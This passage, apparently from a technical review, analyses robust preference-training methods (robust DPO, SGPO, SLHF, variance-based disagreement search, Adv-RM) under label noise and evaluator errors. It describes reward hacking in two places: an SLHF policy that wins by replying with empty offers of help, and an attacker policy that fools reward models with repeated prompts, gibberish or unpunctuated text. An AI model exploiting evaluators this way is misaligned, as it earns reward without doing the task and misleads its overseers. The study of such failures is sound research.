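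In a small test on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups reversed. Results for maths are more contested. Plesner and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards, and a reply by Zhu and Kang (2026), who argue that noise hurts performance.

### The same idea for preference pairs

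Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct DPO for randomly swapped labels. Let ε be the share of swapped pairs, L the DPO loss with the labels as given and L′ the loss with the two answers exchanged. Their loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and its average over random swaps equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

In the gradient, the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair. In the earlier DPO example, the model had mostly learned a pair, and four correct copies with weight 0.2 each cancelled one swapped copy with weight 0.8. At ε = 0.2, the correction adds 1/3 to each weight, so the correct copies have a total weight of 2.13 and the swapped copy has a weight of 1.13. The difference is 1, which equals the total weight of five clean copies.

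However, the weight never falls to zero, so if a pair appears only once and its label is wrong, the model keeps learning the wrong preference at every pass through the data. The correction relies on other, similar pairs to outweigh the error. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%.

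Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels swapped. A sentiment classifier, which had also supplied the correct labels, scored the results. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels, and the corrected version also reached 0.99. Conservative DPO, an older remedy that adds εL′ instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. The test was favourable because the swaps were random. In practice nobody knows the error rate ε exactly, so they suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

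### A corrected loss for SRO

The same reasoning can be used to derive a correction for SRO, but no test of it has been found. Xie and colleagues didn't try any noise correction.

Under relaxation at rate r, a rewrite that the SVM would pass always passes, so the pass loss can stay as it is. A rewrite that the SVM would fail passes with probability r and fails otherwise. The corrected fail loss C_fail must therefore satisfy

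$$r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pass}} + (1-r)\,C_{\text{fail}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} - r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pass}}}{1-r}$$

For 10% relaxation, the fail loss becomes (L_fail − 0.1 · L_pass)/0.9. The table shows the pushes on a toxic rewrite at the first training step, in units of β/2.

| Verdict on the toxic rewrite | How often | Push on the rewrite | Push on copying the input |
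|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, with corrected loss | 90% | −1.22 | +0.11 |
| False pass | 10% | +1 | −1 |
| Average with correction | | −1 | 0 |
| Average without correction | | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Each fail makes the rewrite less likely by a slightly larger amount, to make up for the false passes. It also makes copying slightly more likely, which cancels the false passes' effect of making copying less likely.

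For overkill, the fail loss stays the same and the pass loss becomes (L_pass − r · L_fail)/(1 − r). These corrections recover the average training signal of the original SVM, including any mistakes of its own. They also become noisier as r grows. At 70% relaxation, each fail would push a toxic rewrite down with a strength of 5.7 instead of 1.

However, the correction might not restore SRO's performance. At 10% overkill, it would lengthen the average step by only about 11%, and a slightly higher learning rate would do the same. If J returned to 0.66 with the correction but not with the higher learning rate, the cause would have to be how the individual steps vary.

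### Why SRO may be more sensitive

SRO differs from the RLVR experiments in several ways that could make random errors more harmful.

| | SRO | Cai and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per input | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Inputs per batch | 16 | 128 | 48 |
| Comparison with other answers to the same input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on how far one batch can move the model | None reported | Clipping | Clipping |
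| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With only 16 verdicts per batch, one wrong verdict influences a step much more than it would among hundreds. GRPO also uses *clipping*, which stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved too far within a batch. SRO has a higher learning rate and apparently no such limit, although learning rates for different models aren't directly comparable.

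SRO's lack of a comparison between rewrites probably matters too. A GRPO group has no effect on training if all its answers get the same verdict, whereas SRO trains on every rewrite, even when nearly all of them fail. But the clean SRO run had the same small batches and also lacked a comparison, and it still reached a J of 0.66. These features can explain the collapse only if that run was already close to instability and a few wrong verdicts were enough to destabilize it.

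The RLVR models may also have had a higher initial success rate. Qwen3 8B already passed almost half the unit tests, whereas SRO's paraphraser may have produced few non-toxic rewrites at first. By the earlier base-rate calculation, a low initial success rate would increase the harm from relaxation but not from overkill.

SRO and RLVR also differ less than the coding results suggest, since uncorrected noise left one of Cai and colleagues' maths models worse than before training. A useful experiment would generate eight SRO rewrites of each sentence, subtract their average verdict from each verdict, and repeat the 10% overrides, first at the original learning rate and then at a lower one.

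## A follower that assumes the worst about the labels

Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO) needs only an upper limit on how far the labels as a whole are from the truth, whereas the corrections by Cai and colleagues and by Chowdhury and colleagues need an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced SGPO. (These are not the Xu and colleagues who studied detoxification and dialect.) The leader is the language model, and the follower is an adversary that changes the preference data within the limit to hurt the leader as much as possible.

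### Margins and the ball around them

SGPO describes each preference pair by a single number, its *margin* m, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer. A positive margin means that the model ranks the pair as the label does. DPO's loss on a pair is

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Suppose there are four pairs, with margins of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Their average loss is 0.47.

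The follower may replace this set of margins with any other set that is close to it in *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the margins to turn one set into the other. Lowering one of the four margins from 1 to −1 moves it by 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 2/4 = 0.5. All distributions of margins within a distance ε of the observed one form a *Wasserstein ball* of radius ε. Write P̂ for the observed distribution, which depends on the policy π because the margins do. The game is then

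$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P:\ W(P, \hat P_\pi) \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[\ell(m)\big]$$

With ε = 0.1 and four pairs, the follower can move the margins by 0.4 in total. If it lowers each margin by 0.1, the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.51. It does better by lowering only the last margin, from −0.5 to −0.9, which raises the loss to 0.54.

### How far swapped labels move the margins

If an annotator swaps the two answers in a pair, its margin changes from m to −m, a distance of 2m. Swapping a share p of the pairs, with margins of average size m, therefore moves the distribution by at most 2pm. A ball of radius 0.1 is sure to contain the following shares of swapped labels:

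| Average size of the margins | Share of swaps sure to fit in the ball |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1% |

All margins are zero at the start of training, so swapping every label in the dataset adds no distance. As the model learns and the margins grow, the same wrong labels add more distance, so a fixed radius covers fewer of them. The distance also depends on β, which multiplies the implicit rewards. A seemingly small radius may therefore cover a lot of label noise in one training run and very little in another.

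The distance is *at most* 2pm because some swaps cancel. If one pair has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of −1, swapping both labels leaves the distribution of margins unchanged. The Wasserstein distance is then zero, but training on the swapped labels pushes the model in the opposite direction on both pairs. So even a tiny ball can contain data that would train the model quite differently.

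### The SSAPO loop

Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO) is the algorithm that puts SGPO into practice. It starts from 2,000 pairs with human labels and has the model label further pairs itself. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes answers to new prompts and marks one answer in each pair as better.
2. The algorithm looks for the worst distribution of margins inside the ball and reweights the pairs accordingly.
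3. A policy update trains the model on the reweighted pairs, and the new model does the labelling in the next round.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reports the results of three such rounds. The 2,000 human labels were about a thirtieth of those in the UltraFeedback dataset. Win rates against GPT-4 were about 36% for Mistral 7B and 40% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Those win rates reflect the whole loop, including the extra data that the model labelled for itself. To isolate the follower's contribution, one would compare them with win rates from the same loop at a radius of zero. Measuring how much the follower helps against wrong labels would also require runs with some of the seed labels deliberately swapped, with and without the follower.

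Most of the errors should arise in the first step. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 55% of the time, and the model has learned a slight preference for length. If it labels each pair by picking the answer it prefers, it may pick the longer one every time. Then 45% of its labels are wrong, all favoring the longer answer, and the next model learns from them. Majority voting similarly turned a divided opinion about a toxic phrase into a uniform label.

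### With unrestricted margins, the worst case is a constant

What does the follower do if nothing limits how far it can move a single margin? According to Lemma 3.1 in the paper, the worst-case loss is then the ordinary average loss plus ε. (Xu and colleagues state this for the objective with the opposite sign, as the ordinary average minus ε.)

The proof is short. The slope of ℓ lies between −1 and 0, so moving the margins by ε on average can't raise the average loss by more than ε. The follower gets as close to this limit as it likes by concentrating the whole movement on very few pairs. Take a large dataset in which every margin is 1 and the average loss is 0.313, and let ε be 0.1:

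| Share of pairs moved | New margin of those pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.351 |
| 1% | −9 | 0.400 |
| 0.1% | −99 | 0.412 |
| Limit | −∞ | 0.413 |

In the worst case, a vanishing share of pairs has extremely negative margins. This doesn't resemble a labelling error, which would only turn a margin of 1 into −1.

It also makes the follower useless. The extra loss is 0.1 for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If one policy has a loss of 0.47 and another 0.40, the robust losses are 0.57 and 0.50, and the second is still better. SGPO with unrestricted margins therefore has the same solution as plain DPO on the same data, for any ε.

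### What the regret bound is worth

The main theoretical claim for SGPO is a bound on its *regret*, or how much worse the trained policy does on the true preferences than the best possible policy. Xu and colleagues prove that this regret is O(ε), at most a constant times ε, if the true distribution lies within the ball. By contrast, they say DPO's regret grows linearly with the mismatch between the training data and the true preferences.

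But DPO has the same guarantee inside the ball. Let L̂ be the average loss on the training labels and L* the loss on the true ones, and let π̂ be the policy that DPO finds and π* the best policy. If the true margins are within ε of the observed ones under both policies, then L̂ and L* differ by at most ε for each of them, and

$$L^*(\hat\pi) \le \hat L(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon \le \hat L(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \le L^*(\pi^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

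The middle step holds because π̂ has the lowest loss on the training labels. The argument doesn't use a follower, so plain DPO's regret is at most 2ε.

The claimed advantage comes from comparing SGPO's bound for a true distribution inside the ball with DPO's bound for one outside it, where SGPO's guarantee doesn't apply. When margins are unrestricted, the two methods have the same solution, so any lower bound on DPO's regret also applies to SGPO's.

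The bound is also weak at realistic error rates. An untrained model has margins of zero and a loss of 0.69. Suppose 10% of the training labels are swapped, and the best policy gives every correctly labelled pair the margin in the first column below.

| Margin | Distance ε caused by the swaps | Guaranteed regret, 2ε | Regret of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
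| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.64 |

At a margin of 1, the guarantee allows a result slightly worse than not training at all. In this setting, if more than an eighth of the labels are wrong, it allows an even worse result, whatever the margin. Gao and colleagues collected estimates of crowd workers' error rates, and all of them are above an eighth. Their own experiments did far better than the bound, and the bound doesn't explain why real training is robust.

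### What a limited window changes

In practice, SSAPO restricts the margins to a bounded window. If the window runs from −3 to 3, the follower can no longer move a margin to −99, so it has to choose which pairs to change. Because the loss is convex, its best strategy is to move margins all the way to −3, starting with the lowest, until it has used up its allowed distance.

The next table applies this to the four pairs. The second column shows how much loss the follower gains per unit of distance by moving a pair to −3. The other columns show each pair's weight in a training step. These weights come from the exact solution of this small game, so SSAPO's own weights may differ.

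| Margin | Loss gained per unit of distance | Weight in plain DPO | Weight at ε = 0.1 | Weight at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The follower adds weight to the pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, and the amount depends heavily on the window. With a window from −100 to 100, the last pair's weight at ε = 0.1 would rise only from 0.622 to 0.624, which is nearly plain DPO. Reporting the radius without the window therefore gives little information about how robust the training is.

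The extra weight helps when a hard pair is labelled correctly. Under label noise it can easily do harm, because plain DPO already gives swapped labels the most weight where the model had the ranking right, and the follower adds to that weight. If the last pair is mislabelled, its true margin is +0.5, and the follower strengthens the push in the wrong direction by 5% at ε = 0.1 and by 27% at ε = 0.5.

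The ball of radius 0.5 includes the corrected data, which are only 0.25 away. But the follower selects the data with the highest loss, and correcting the label would lower the loss, so it never selects the corrected data. It therefore prepares the leader for data with a higher loss than the observed data, even though the correct data have a lower loss when the model has rightly not fitted a wrong label.

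The opposite case is a wrong label that the model has already fitted. If the pair with a margin of 2 is mislabelled, its true margin is −2, so the true data are worse than they look. But the follower moves that pair last, because moving it increases the loss least per unit of distance.

This matters when the model labels pairs itself. If it marks the answer with the higher implicit reward as better, every new pair starts with a positive margin, and the pairs with the smallest margins have the least certain labels. Training gives these pairs the extra weight. Dropping them might work better, given that missing verdicts hurt SRO less than wrong ones.

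The follower also can't reverse a label's effect on training, only make it stronger or weaker. Whatever distribution it chooses, the loss still falls when a pair's margin rises, so every step favours the answer marked as better. If the model's labels always favour the longer answer, reweighting them can't produce an example that favours the shorter one. Correct labels from the human seed pairs can outweigh this error if they get enough weight, much as the trusted set did in Ren and colleagues' method. But SSAPO's follower chooses weights that raise the loss, whereas their method chose weights that lowered the loss on trusted examples.

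### Other worst cases

SGPO is one of a family of methods, called *distributionally robust optimisation*, that train against the worst distribution near the observed one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them to robust control, in which a controller must work even if the machine behaves differently from its model. In preference training, the uncertain part is the preference data. The survey describes robust versions of both DPO and REBEL, another preference-learning method. Most of this work does not use the terms leader and follower, but minimising over policies a maximum over distributions is a zero-sum Stackelberg game. The methods differ mainly in what the adversary may change.

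*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the observed distribution over whole examples, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label. Its Wasserstein version, WDPO, can therefore count a swapped label as a change even when the prompt and answers stay the same. For simplicity, suppose each swap counts as a distance of 1 and the adversary can change nothing else. A radius of 0.1 then allows the adversary to swap up to 10% of the labels throughout training, however large the margins get.

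This adversary behaves very differently from SGPO's. Swapping a label raises a pair's loss by exactly its margin, since

$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$$

so the most damaging swaps are in the pairs that the model is surest about. To limit the damage, the leader has to keep its largest margins small. Conservative DPO, the older remedy that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, has a similar effect, except that it assumes the same share of swaps for all pairs.

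The same paper also proposes KLDPO, which measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On a fixed dataset, its adversary can only give some pairs more weight, not change the pairs or their labels. The worst-case weight on a pair increases exponentially with its loss.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) mainly addresses changes in prompts, such as when a model trains mostly on casual questions and then receives mostly technical ones. The paper's robust DPO lets the adversary choose any distribution within a *total variation distance* ρ of the training data, so it can move up to a share ρ of the probability. If the adversary can only reweight existing pairs, it moves that share from the pairs with the lowest loss to those with the highest.

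The weights for the four pairs show how much the choice of adversary matters. Each adversary has a limit of 0.1, but in different units, so the pattern across a row means more than the exact values.

| What the adversary may do | Margin 2 | Margin 1 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain DPO) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Lower margins, down to −3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
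| Relocate a tenth of the total weight | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Swap a tenth of the labels | −0.28 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The negative weight in the last row means that training lowers the largest margin. This undoes some of the damage if that pair is mislabelled, but otherwise it makes the model less confident about a pair it had right. Relocating weight makes sense when the labels are right and hard pairs will be more common after training, but it is the worst of the four if the pair with the margin of −0.5 is mislabelled. All three adversaries provide robustness in some sense, but only the last is designed for wrong labels.

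*TPO* (2026) separates these kinds of uncertainty. It sorts the data into groups and sets one limit on how far the mix of groups may shift, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. Going from 70% casual and 30% medical questions to 60% and 40% is a shift of 0.1. Each group also gets two Wasserstein radii, one for prompts and one for preferences. A developer who trusts the doctors who labelled the medical answers more than the crowd workers who labelled the rest could give the medical group a smaller preference radius. The developer still has to choose all these radii, and choosing the preference radii requires at least a rough idea of how wrong the labels are.

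An adversary can also help decide which labels to collect. Formenti and colleagues train a follower to find comparisons on which several preference models disagree, and propose these as candidates for additional supervision. That supervision could correct a label's direction as well as its weight.

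## Two language models that play against a learned preference model

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (SLHF), which Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause presented at ICLR in 2026, both players are language models. The leader answers a prompt, the follower sees the answer and tries to write a better one, and a learned preference model compares the two. Because this follower writes new text, it can produce comparisons that nobody has labelled, whereas the follower in SSAPO, from Xu and colleagues, could only reweight existing pairs. Formenti and colleagues later used the same order of play to search for the preference model's mistakes.

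### The game

Let x be the prompt, y the leader's answer and y′ the follower's reply. The preference model estimates p(y ≻ y′|x), the probability that people prefer y. With π for the leader's policy and ω for the follower's, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot|x,y)}\, p(y \succ y'|x) + \tau_F\, \mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, \omega_{\text{ref}})\Big] - \tau_L\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

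The KL terms penalise each player for moving away from its reference model, with strengths set by τ_F and τ_L. In practice, one network plays both roles. As the follower, it receives the first answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!"

In the earlier game with a cliff, the follower knew only the leader's probabilities. Here it sees the actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by being unpredictable. Without the penalties, the game always has a solution in which the leader gives one fixed answer to each prompt. The players' payoffs also add up to a constant, so a poor reply can only help the leader.

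### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | People who still prefer the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
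| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader chooses A, the answer that loses by the smallest margin. Under ordinary RLHF, the result depends on which pairs people compared. The reward model ranks A first if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, but ranks B first if they contain only comparisons of B with C and C with A. A third method, Nash learning from human feedback, has two models answer at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Its solution here is to choose at random, with a 50% chance of A, 20% of B and 30% of C.

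The follower also gives users a sensible second attempt. Suppose the three groups are equally large, a user's favourite answer is A, and the first answer is random. Two independent draws from the Nash solution include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. An SLHF follower always replies with the answer that beats the previous one, so it reaches A within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three.

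Pásztor and colleagues therefore use "robust" to mean robust to cyclic preferences and to the choice of training pairs. Even robustness to the choice of pairs depends on the preference model. If nobody compared A with C, a pairwise preference model has no direct evidence about that pair either, and SLHF will use whatever that model predicts.

### What SLHF achieved

The main experiments fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The scores below are the preference model's average output, where 0.5 is a tie.

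| Model | Against the original model | Against the Nash-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Nash learning | 0.72 | – |
| SLHF leader | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SLHF follower | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The leader only tied with the Nash-trained model, so the advantage came from the second attempt. But a second attempt alone isn't enough. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, it scored 0.49 against them, while the SLHF follower scored 0.61 against its leader's answers. The follower also improved on the other models' answers, scoring 0.60 to 0.80.

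Pásztor and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO version of the same starting model reached 33.4%. On IFEval, which checks by program whether answers follow explicit instructions, the leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7% and the follower from 59.9% to 61.9%, so much of the gap between them existed before training.

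### The preference model's errors

The preference model in the small experiments combined five reward models, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with lower values better for the last two. Its output was the share of the five on which one answer did at least as well as the other. On held-out human ratings, the reward models for coherence, helpfulness and correctness were right only 59 to 61% of the time, while the one for complexity was right 65% of the time and the one for verbosity 78%.

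The same preference model provided both the training feedback and the scores, so a score of 0.80 shows that the follower learned to win the game but not that people would prefer its answers. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence of what people prefer because a different model supplied the feedback during training.

In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.85, the highest score among five settings, by answering every prompt with a short offer to help and no information. Even if these replies won every comparison on brevity and simplicity, they would have needed to win about 75% of those on helpfulness, correctness and coherence to average 0.85. People would be unlikely to agree with those wins, so they look like systematic false passes.

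Pásztor and colleagues did not test how SLHF responds to different rates or kinds of evaluator error, though they list its reliance on a well-specified preference model as a limitation. To see what could happen, suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, so A is best. The preference model predicts the first two preferences correctly but may get the third wrong.

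| Estimated preference for A over C | Leader's answer | Follower's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | A | A |
| 40% | A | C |
| 20% | B | A |

If the error is moderate, the follower replaces the best answer with the worst. If it is larger, the leader avoids A because the preference model predicts that A will lose badly to C. The leader judges each answer by its worst comparison, so a single mistake can rule out a good answer, while the leader will choose a bad answer only if the preference model favours it over every possible reply.

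Both errors also create a cycle that isn't in the human preferences. Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 answers to each prompt and found cycles in their preference model's predictions for 57% of prompts. Some of these cycles probably reflect real conflicts, for example between brevity and helpfulness, but others may be mistakes, and SLHF treats both kinds the same way.

### Searching for disagreement

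Formenti and colleagues keep the order of play but change what the players compete over. They train five preference models on separate sets of prompts and measure how much the models disagree about a pair of answers. If the five put the probability that people prefer the first answer at 75, 70, 65, 55 and 45%, the variance is 0.0116. If all five put it at 90%, the variance is zero. The follower looks for replies that raise this variance, and the leader looks for answers that keep it low:

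$$\min_\pi \max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi,\ y' \sim \omega(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x, y, y')\big]$$

One prompt in the experiments is a word problem about how many packs of utensils someone needs to get 50 spoons, if each pack has 30 utensils split equally between knives, forks and spoons. The leader reached the right answer, 5, through muddled reasoning. The follower gave a brief, confident answer of 17. A preference model that rewards clarity could easily rank the follower's response higher, so a human label on the pair would be useful for training it.

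The leader's role is less obvious, since a follower could search for disagreement on its own. Formenti and colleagues suspected that a follower trained against an unchanging leader would exploit that leader's quirks rather than write useful replies. When they froze the leader, the follower satisfied all the instructions in 28.3% of IFEval prompts, compared with 35.1% when they trained both players.

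### The equilibrium and a two-speed algorithm

With penalties on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it has a formula. Let u(x, y, y′) be the follower's payoff, here the variance. Then

$$\omega^*(y'|x,y) \propto \omega_{\text{ref}}(y'|x,y)\; e^{u(x,y,y')/\tau_F}, \qquad \pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{-V(x,y)/\tau_L}$$

$$V(x,y) = \tau_F \log \sum_{y'} \omega_{\text{ref}}(y'|x,y)\; e^{u(x,y,y')/\tau_F}$$

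The follower starts from its reference model and shifts probability towards replies that cause disagreement. V is the most the follower can achieve against answer y after its penalty is subtracted. The leader shifts probability towards answers with a low V.

Suppose the leader can give answer A or B, and the follower has two replies to each. After A, one reply causes disagreement of 0 and the other 0.18. After B, both cause 0.10. The reference models pick each option with equal probability, and both penalties have strength 0.05. If the follower replied at random, A would be slightly better for the leader, with average disagreement of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for B. But after A, the trained follower picks the reply that causes 0.18 about 97% of the time. V is therefore about 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so the leader gives A only 28% of the time.

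The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent (SMIDA), approaches this equilibrium in small steps. At each step, a player mixes its current policy with its reference model and then reweights the result by payoff. With step sizes η_F and η_L, the updates are

$$\omega_{t+1} \propto \omega_t^{\,1-\eta_F\tau_F}\; \omega_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_F\tau_F}\; e^{\eta_F u}, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta_L\tau_L}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_L\tau_L}\; e^{-\eta_L \hat r_t}$$

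where r̂_t is what the follower currently achieves against an answer, after its penalty. The convergence theorem requires the follower to learn faster:

$$0 < \eta_L\tau_L < \eta_F\tau_F \le 1$$

The bound on the follower's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − η_Fτ_F at each step, and the leader's by 1 − η_Lτ_L. If η_Fτ_F is 0.5 and η_Lτ_L is 0.1, ten steps reduce the follower's bound to 0.1% of its initial value and the leader's to 35%. The follower has to converge quickly because the leader uses r̂_t as an estimate of V. A follower that is still learning achieves less than V, so the leader underestimates how much disagreement an answer can cause. An unfinished inner problem caused errors in bilevel RLHF too, where it distorted the hypergradient.

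The theorem holds for any fixed payoff u. If u is the probability that the follower's reply wins, the game becomes SLHF. Pásztor and colleagues proved convergence only for the average of the policies over training, and the new theorem also covers the final policy.

However, the theorem assumes that the algorithm can store and update a probability for every possible answer. For language models, Formenti and colleagues use an approximate version with sampled gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. Training this version was often unstable until they gradually raised the follower's learning rate from the same as the leader's to 2.5 times the leader's. The theorem also takes the payoff as given, so it can't show that disagreement is a good sign of error.

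### Does disagreement reveal errors?

To test this, Formenti and colleagues used a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as an *oracle* that stands in for human judgement. It labelled the comparisons used to train the five preference models and the 37,614 new comparisons used to check them. The models' average prediction agreed with the oracle on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth where the models disagreed least with each other, and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

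Variance still detects errors only moderately well. Its AUROC is 0.670, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct verdict. Guessing would give 0.5. The most disputed tenth of comparisons contains only about 17% of all errors.

| Measure | AUROC | Error rate in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Closeness of the average prediction to 50% | 0.707 | 47.5% |
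| Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of disagreement | 0.654 | 39.7% |

On existing data, closeness to 50% detects errors better than variance does, but it would be useless in the game because the follower could maximise it by copying the leader's answer word for word. All five models would then predict exactly 50%, and nobody would learn anything from the comparison. The variance game doesn't reward copying, because identical answers give a variance of zero.

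### What the search found

Formenti and colleagues compared the trained leader and follower with the same two models before training. They flagged every comparison whose variance was above the 90th percentile for the untrained pair. Training raised the flagged share from 10% to 33.7% over 5,000 comparisons. They then had the oracle judge 1,600 comparisons from each pair, repeating each judgment until it had made eleven. The table gives the results, including some counts calculated from their percentages.

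| | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reversed by the five models' average | 549 (34.3%) | 310 (19.4%) |
| Flagged | about 160 (10%) | about 520 (32%) |
| Flagged and reversed | 70 (4.4%) | 154 (9.6%) |
| Share of flagged comparisons that were reversed | about 44% | 30% |
| Share of reversals that were flagged | 13% | 49% |

The paper's main result is that training more than doubled the yield of flagged errors. But the untrained pair produced more errors overall, and a larger share of its flagged comparisons were errors. Perhaps the trained follower often writes clearly worse replies, which would make many comparisons easy to judge.

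Whether the game is useful depends on whether text generation or human labeling is the bottleneck. If it is generation, the trained pair is better, because the untrained pair would need about 3,500 comparisons to produce 154 flagged errors. If it is labeling, the untrained pair is better, because 100 labels would uncover about 44 errors among its flagged comparisons and 30 among the trained pair's. Even 100 unselected comparisons from the untrained pair would contain about 34 errors.

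This calculation assumes that a tenth of the untrained pair's comparisons in the smaller sample were flagged, as in the full sample. It also counts near-ties, which matter less. If only reversals of preferences stronger than 80 to 20 count, the shares are about 26% and 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trained pair's errors could still be more valuable, because they come from models that optimise against the evaluator, as a policy in RLHF does. Retraining the evaluator on equal numbers of labels from each source would test this.

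The leader was a reasonable language model, although it was trained only to avoid disagreement. The oracle preferred the leader's answers to a Nash-trained model's 54.9% of the time, and to an SLHF leader's 50.7% of the time, which is nearly a tie.

### Errors that all five models share

If all five preference models make the same mistake, their variance is low, so nothing directs the follower to those cases. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, the average prediction was wrong 8% of the time. Shared mistakes are likely because all five models started from the same Qwen2.5 model and learned from the same oracle. If the oracle favors confident answers too strongly, all five can learn that bias, and the test would not detect it because errors are defined by the oracle's judgments.

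All the models in the game had 1.5 billion parameters, and no people judged the answers. Formenti and colleagues also didn't relabel the comparisons they found and retrain the preference models, so they leave open whether the search makes an evaluator more robust.

### Retraining the evaluator on its failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did take that step. Their method, Adv-RM, trains one policy to attack a target reward model R₁ with the help of a second reward model R₂. The attacker's reward for an answer y is

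$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the original model's answers, and the constant C makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacker must therefore find answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. This attack looks only for false passes, whereas the variance game accepts disagreement in either direction.

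It found strange ones in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79 to 100% of the pairs they checked, depending on the model.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among a model's ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacker's answers. This is compatible with the variance results, where disagreement was somewhat informative on ordinary answers too, because the two tests measure different things. A preference model can misjudge a pair of good answers, and disagreement may help detect that error even if it is a poor guide to how good each answer is.

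To retrain the target, they paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer that the target had scored above average, and marked the ordinary answer as better. This needs no new human labels but relies on the second reward model being right. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

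RLHF kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward model as with an ordinary one. In a synthetic test, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. The score on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks existing pairs correctly, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. As in the DPO experiments with flipped labels, a difference that mattered in training barely affected ranking accuracy.

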